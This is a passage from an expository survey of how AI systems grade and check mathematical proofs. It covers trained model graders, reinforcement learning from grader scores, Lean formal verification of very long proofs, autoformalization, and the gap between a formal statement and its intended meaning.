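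The label can be correct even if most readings miss a flaw. If each reading has a 10% chance of finding it, 64 independent readings will find it about six times on average, and all of them will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the grader misses the flaw in every reading, the proof gets a score of 1, and the next grader is trained on that wrong label. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced expert labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

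For the competition tests, the finished model wrote 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
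| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The third is 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 readings. The whole system worked well, but without results from a version that leaves out the second grader or the self-assessment, it's unclear how much either contributed.

Others have since trained graders in similar ways. *AdvancedMathBench* describes a grader that also learned from a second grader's scores. It reads each proof eight times and passes only those it accepts every time. This grader did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a large improvement from training a grader, but suggests that the grader mostly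 learned how strict to be and how to recognise faults of style, such as missing justifications, rather than getting better at mathematics.

*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to judge each step of a proof. Some of the training labels come from proofs that a proof assistant has checked. The grader's reward is based on the share of correct steps it accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a grader that gives every step the same verdict earns nothing on a proof with both kinds of step.

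### Teaching a small model

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion. This taught it to write proofs but also made its failed attempts extremely long. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 proofs per problem. GPT-OSS-20B scored each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for the problem.

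To choose the grader's instructions, the researchers used 438 solutions to 22 problems that people had already marked. They subtracted each problem's average from the scores before comparing them, just as the training loop does. These are GPT-OSS-20B's average errors in points:

| Instructions | Average error |
|---|---|
| From the Open Proof Corpus | 1.57 |
| Simple | 1.56 |
| From ProofBench, flexible | 1.43 |
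| From an olympiad-solving system | 1.36 |
| From ProofBench, strict | 1.21 |

In Ma and colleagues' study, strict instructions could have helped weaker graders simply by lowering all their scores. That can't explain the result here, because the subtraction removes any constant difference. But strict instructions may also lead the student to prefer the marking scheme's method, which this test doesn't measure. The instructions allow other valid methods, but they also require the grader to penalise any missing step of the scheme.

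A larger grader was hardly better, and adding a reference solution to the scheme made the scores slightly worse. Those comparisons used Gemini 3 Pro's scores as the standard, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison with human marks.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded the final tests:

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After copying proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
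| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| The same, with a long search for each proof | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, the training grader | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% |

Training on the grader's scores added 11.6 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where copying had already brought most of the gain. By these scores, the student ended up writing better proofs than its grader. Its best results came from a search that generates many proofs, combines them and selects one. This takes about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt, but because the student is so small, Qu and colleagues estimate that it costs no more than a third as much as Gemini 3 Pro.

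### Do higher scores mean better proofs?

An experienced evaluator on the QED-Nano team read some of the proofs and mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades, which were sometimes slightly too generous. They disagreed most on a geometry problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for which the search had produced pages of algebra that used one letter for two different quantities and skipped long calculations. Gemini gave this proof 7 points and the evaluator gave it 0. The evaluator gave the student 7 of 42 points on that olympiad for single attempts and 14 with a search, so the search did improve the proofs overall.

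The evaluator found no clear sign that the student had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses, but this check wasn't fully independent of Gemini. The algebra in one long geometry proof was too complicated to check, so the evaluator trusted Gemini's verdict.

In one stage of training, Li and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade a 30-billion-parameter student model. The student's score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1% during that stage, while its score on the easier half barely changed. The student also repaired failed proofs and practised on its rare successes in the same stage, so the grader's scores may not explain the whole gain. After training, the student searched for proofs at length, and human experts gave it 35 of 42 points on both the 2025 international olympiad and the 2026 US olympiad. Good marks from human experts are better evidence of sound proofs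 than a rising training score, but the search accounts for much of this result. The student's single attempts, which were graded automatically, scored 21 on the international olympiad and 15 on the US olympiad.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest outside check. Its system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model by the chip company NVIDIA. One version was trained with DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for proofs, but without the part for self-assessment. The system entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where official markers gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The system's own graders had estimated about 32 points, as did a later panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Although the panel's models came from other companies, they overrated the proofs for the same two problems as the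 system's graders.

The system accepts a proof only if two of the trained versions each pass it eight times. The researchers tested this rule on 300 proofs, many of them hard to judge, with the panel's verdicts as the standard:

| Passes required | False passes (of wrong proofs) | False fails (of correct proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

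Rejecting four fifths of correct proofs would make this rule useless for marking homework, but in a search a false fail only delays the work, because the proof stays in the pool and the system can still submit it. A false pass is worse because it ends the search with a wrong proof. One proof passed all 16 readings even though it relied on an invalid rearrangement of columns and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. Li and colleagues' student made a similar mistake on an olympiad problem about tiling a grid.

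### When no grader can solve the problem

On research problems, a grader may not have a solution, and experts may have too little time to write one. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a candidate solution by how much it helps a model answer related questions whose answers are known. The model gets the original problem and the candidate solution in its prompt, then tries each related question many times. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. If the model answers one related question correctly in 7 of 10 attempts and another in 5 of 10, the score is 12 / 20 = 0.6.

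One of their problems comes down to counting certain subsets, called left cells, of a group of symmetries. The correct answer is 11,504, but a wrong solution gives 170 because it counts a different feature of the group. A related question is how many left cells another group has, so a model that follows the wrong solution should get this question wrong too.

The researchers collected 70 such problems from university mathematicians, with up to two related questions each. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had failed to solve more than half of them. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by models, of which four were correct. The researchers compared their method with ordinary blind grading on a scale from 1 to 10, using 64 calls for each. The table shows how often the top-ranked solution was correct, and how often a random correct solution scored higher than a random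 wrong one.

| Model | Top-ranked correct, ordinary grading | Top-ranked correct, related questions | Correct above wrong, ordinary grading | Correct above wrong, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |

The method helped most with expert solutions, which were often short and relied on intuition. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on 49% of problems with ordinary grading and on 83% with related questions. A solution's wording seems to matter less when the grader has to use the solution.

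The advantage was largest on problems the model could almost never solve. On easier competition problems, ordinary grading picked a correct solution 94% of the time, compared with 86% for scoring solutions by the model's answers to related questions. The model could answer those questions whichever solution was in its prompt, so its success was little evidence that the solution was correct. The score is just as uninformative when the related questions are so hard that the model always fails.

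Someone also has to supply the related questions and their answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each problem, together with its related questions and their solutions. When they had models write the related questions, the method still beat ordinary grading on graduate-level problems. That result is less certain because models had also decided which solutions in the test were correct.

All these problems have a short final answer, which makes the method hard to apply to proofs. The faulty induction from earlier would probably score well, because its formula for the sum of odd numbers is true and gives correct answers to related questions. The method can also undervalue a correct proof that uses a trick specific to one problem. Son and colleagues tested it only for ranking finished solutions. Using it as a training reward would require many additional attempts for every proof the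 student writes.

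## Proofs written for a computer to check

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, in which each expression has an exact meaning. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular such language among mathematicians. New proofs can build on its library, Mathlib, a large collection of definitions and theorems that Lean has checked. Like the Python interpreter when it checks an answer to a puzzle, Lean accepts any answer that follows the rules and needs no reference solution.

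Here are two proofs that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

```
import Mathlib

theorem by_library (m n : Nat) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) :=
  hm.add_odd hn

theorem by_algebra (m n : Nat) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

In both examples, the part before ":=" states that if m and n are odd natural numbers, then m + n is even. The rest is the proof. Lean accepts both proofs. The first cites a theorem from Mathlib. The second is the earlier algebraic answer, with m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1, and leaves the arithmetic to an automatic procedure called omega.

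Lean would reject the earlier answer by examples, because no rule derives a claim about all odd numbers from a few examples. It would also reject the faulty induction, because one of its equations is false. But Lean also rejects a proof that has the right idea but is missing one detail, so the author has to fill even the gaps that a human reader would forgive.

A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. A bug could let a false proof through, so users are advised to run several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers on valid and invalid proofs, and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they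 accept and then by how many valid proofs they reject. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

### Two very long proofs

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

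Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Their announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four reasons for confidence:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
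4. Several checkers, including Lean's kernel and con-leche, accepted the proof.

Only the first of these required mathematical judgement, and nobody had to understand the proof. It also helped that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to suit what they could prove.

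In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version from November 25, which is less than half a percent of the original length. Lean accepts both versions, though a human reader would find them very different to grade.

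The other proof shows that the known list of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, is complete. The original version takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) announced a Lean version on October 26. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

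The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the theorem is true but that its published proof, which human readers had accepted, was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) got around the problem by a different route.

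### Checking the statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

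A mistake that makes a statement false does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose an author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem would have no cases to cover, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The statement of the classification is much harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing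 from the list, and the theorem would be false. A proof doesn't rule out every mistake, though, because a theorem that every simple group is on the list stays true if the list also contains something that doesn't belong there.

Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who learns only that Lean accepted the code could easily assume that it did.

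### Translating an ordinary proof

One way to grade a proof written in prose is to have a language model translate it into Lean and let Lean check the translation. This works only if the translation preserves the original argument, including its mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* tested seven models on 744 problems from the miniF2F and MATH-500 collections. The models translated each problem and its proof in the original wording and in four versions that other models had reworded without changing the mathematics. A translation counted as successful if Lean accepted it and a grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that both the statement and the proof matched the text.

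These are some of the success rates on miniF2F:

| Translator | Original wording | One of the rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 1.2% | 12.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 22.5% |
| ProofBridge | 21.3% | 17.6% |

ProofBridge, a model trained to translate proofs into Lean, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on the original wording but lost to it on all four rewordings. Each model had only one attempt per text, so chance explains some of the variation. When ProofBridge translated each text eight times, wording had a small but consistent effect. Lean's check doesn't depend on writing style, but a grader that relies on a translation into Lean can still fail a correct proof because of its wording.

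False passes are a bigger danger. The researchers also changed a single number or symbol in a proof, often making it wrong, and checked whether the translation kept the change. In the cases where the grader could tell, five of the seven models kept the change only 6.3% of the time on average, and otherwise restored the original. The two models built for translation, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, did better, but kept only 41.8% and 26.1% of the changes. In one proof, the researchers changed "Rewrite 4 as 2²" to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and ProofBridge still wrote 2² in Lean.

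If a model repaired the faulty induction this way, Lean would accept the result. That would show the theorem is true, but not that the student had proved it. The study's prompts may have encouraged such repairs, because they asked for code that Lean would accept. A prompt that tells the model to preserve errors might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

The success rates also depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash's judgement. The researchers manually checked 100 of its verdicts on statements and agreed with 94; they checked another 100 on proofs and agreed with 90. A second grader, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with Gemini on 88.5% of statements (kappa 0.74) and 84.5% of proofs (kappa 0.69). Grading errors could distort the comparison between wordings if they were more common for some wordings than for others. *APE-Bench* (2025), which tests models on changes to a Lean library, also depends on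 model graders. After Lean accepts a change, three models vote on whether it does what the task required, and their verdict matches a human expert's in 90.6% of cases.

### Grading proofs that are already correct

Mathlib's reviewers often send back proofs that Lean has accepted. They want proofs that are clear, follow the library's conventions and produce results that others can reuse. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether language models can make the same judgements. The test used 218 theorems and definitions from Mathlib, each in the version its author first submitted and the version reviewers accepted.

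A grader scored each version separately, without knowing that another existed. It gave 1 to 10 points for each of five qualities: use of existing results, use of automation, clear structure, a well-chosen statement and adherence to Mathlib's conventions. It could also search the library as it was before the change. The table shows how often the accepted version scored higher:

| Grader | Accepted version preferred | Cost per pair |
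|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

All six did better than the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, an author had proved something that already followed from a result in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced the proof with one line citing that result. Every grader scored the longer proof lower in every run. By the same standard, the second proof about odd numbers above is worse than the first, though both are correct.

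Claude Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage, because Caldwell used the same model to choose pairs with significant differences. All the graders were also inconsistent, and each changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts when run again on the same pairs. They could help reviewers decide what to look at first, but a single verdict is a poor reason to reject someone's work.

### The cost of a formal proof

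Formal proofs used to take years. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* lists 5 years for the four colour theorem, 11 for the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, and 6 for the odd order theorem. The odd order theorem is just one part of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom's agents completed in 24 days. Taylor provides instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results.

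The largest proofs still need unusually powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. Compiling the code took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided.

In some fields, the Mathlib library lacks even the definitions needed to state a problem. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, requires more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. AI can help fill such gaps. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line library that other proofs can build on, based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

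Size alone doesn't make a library useful, though. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team working on the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. An AI company had produced a complete formal proof, but the team found it easier to start again, with help from AI, than to clean up the company's code. Avigad and colleagues, who specialize in formal proofs, argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics.

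They acknowledge that the verdict matters more for a new result. OpenAI published a prose proof and a Lean proof that certain solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, break down in finite time. The prose proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean proof left little doubt that the result is correct.

The same gap between checking a proof and understanding it exists for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The November 22 draft is 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.
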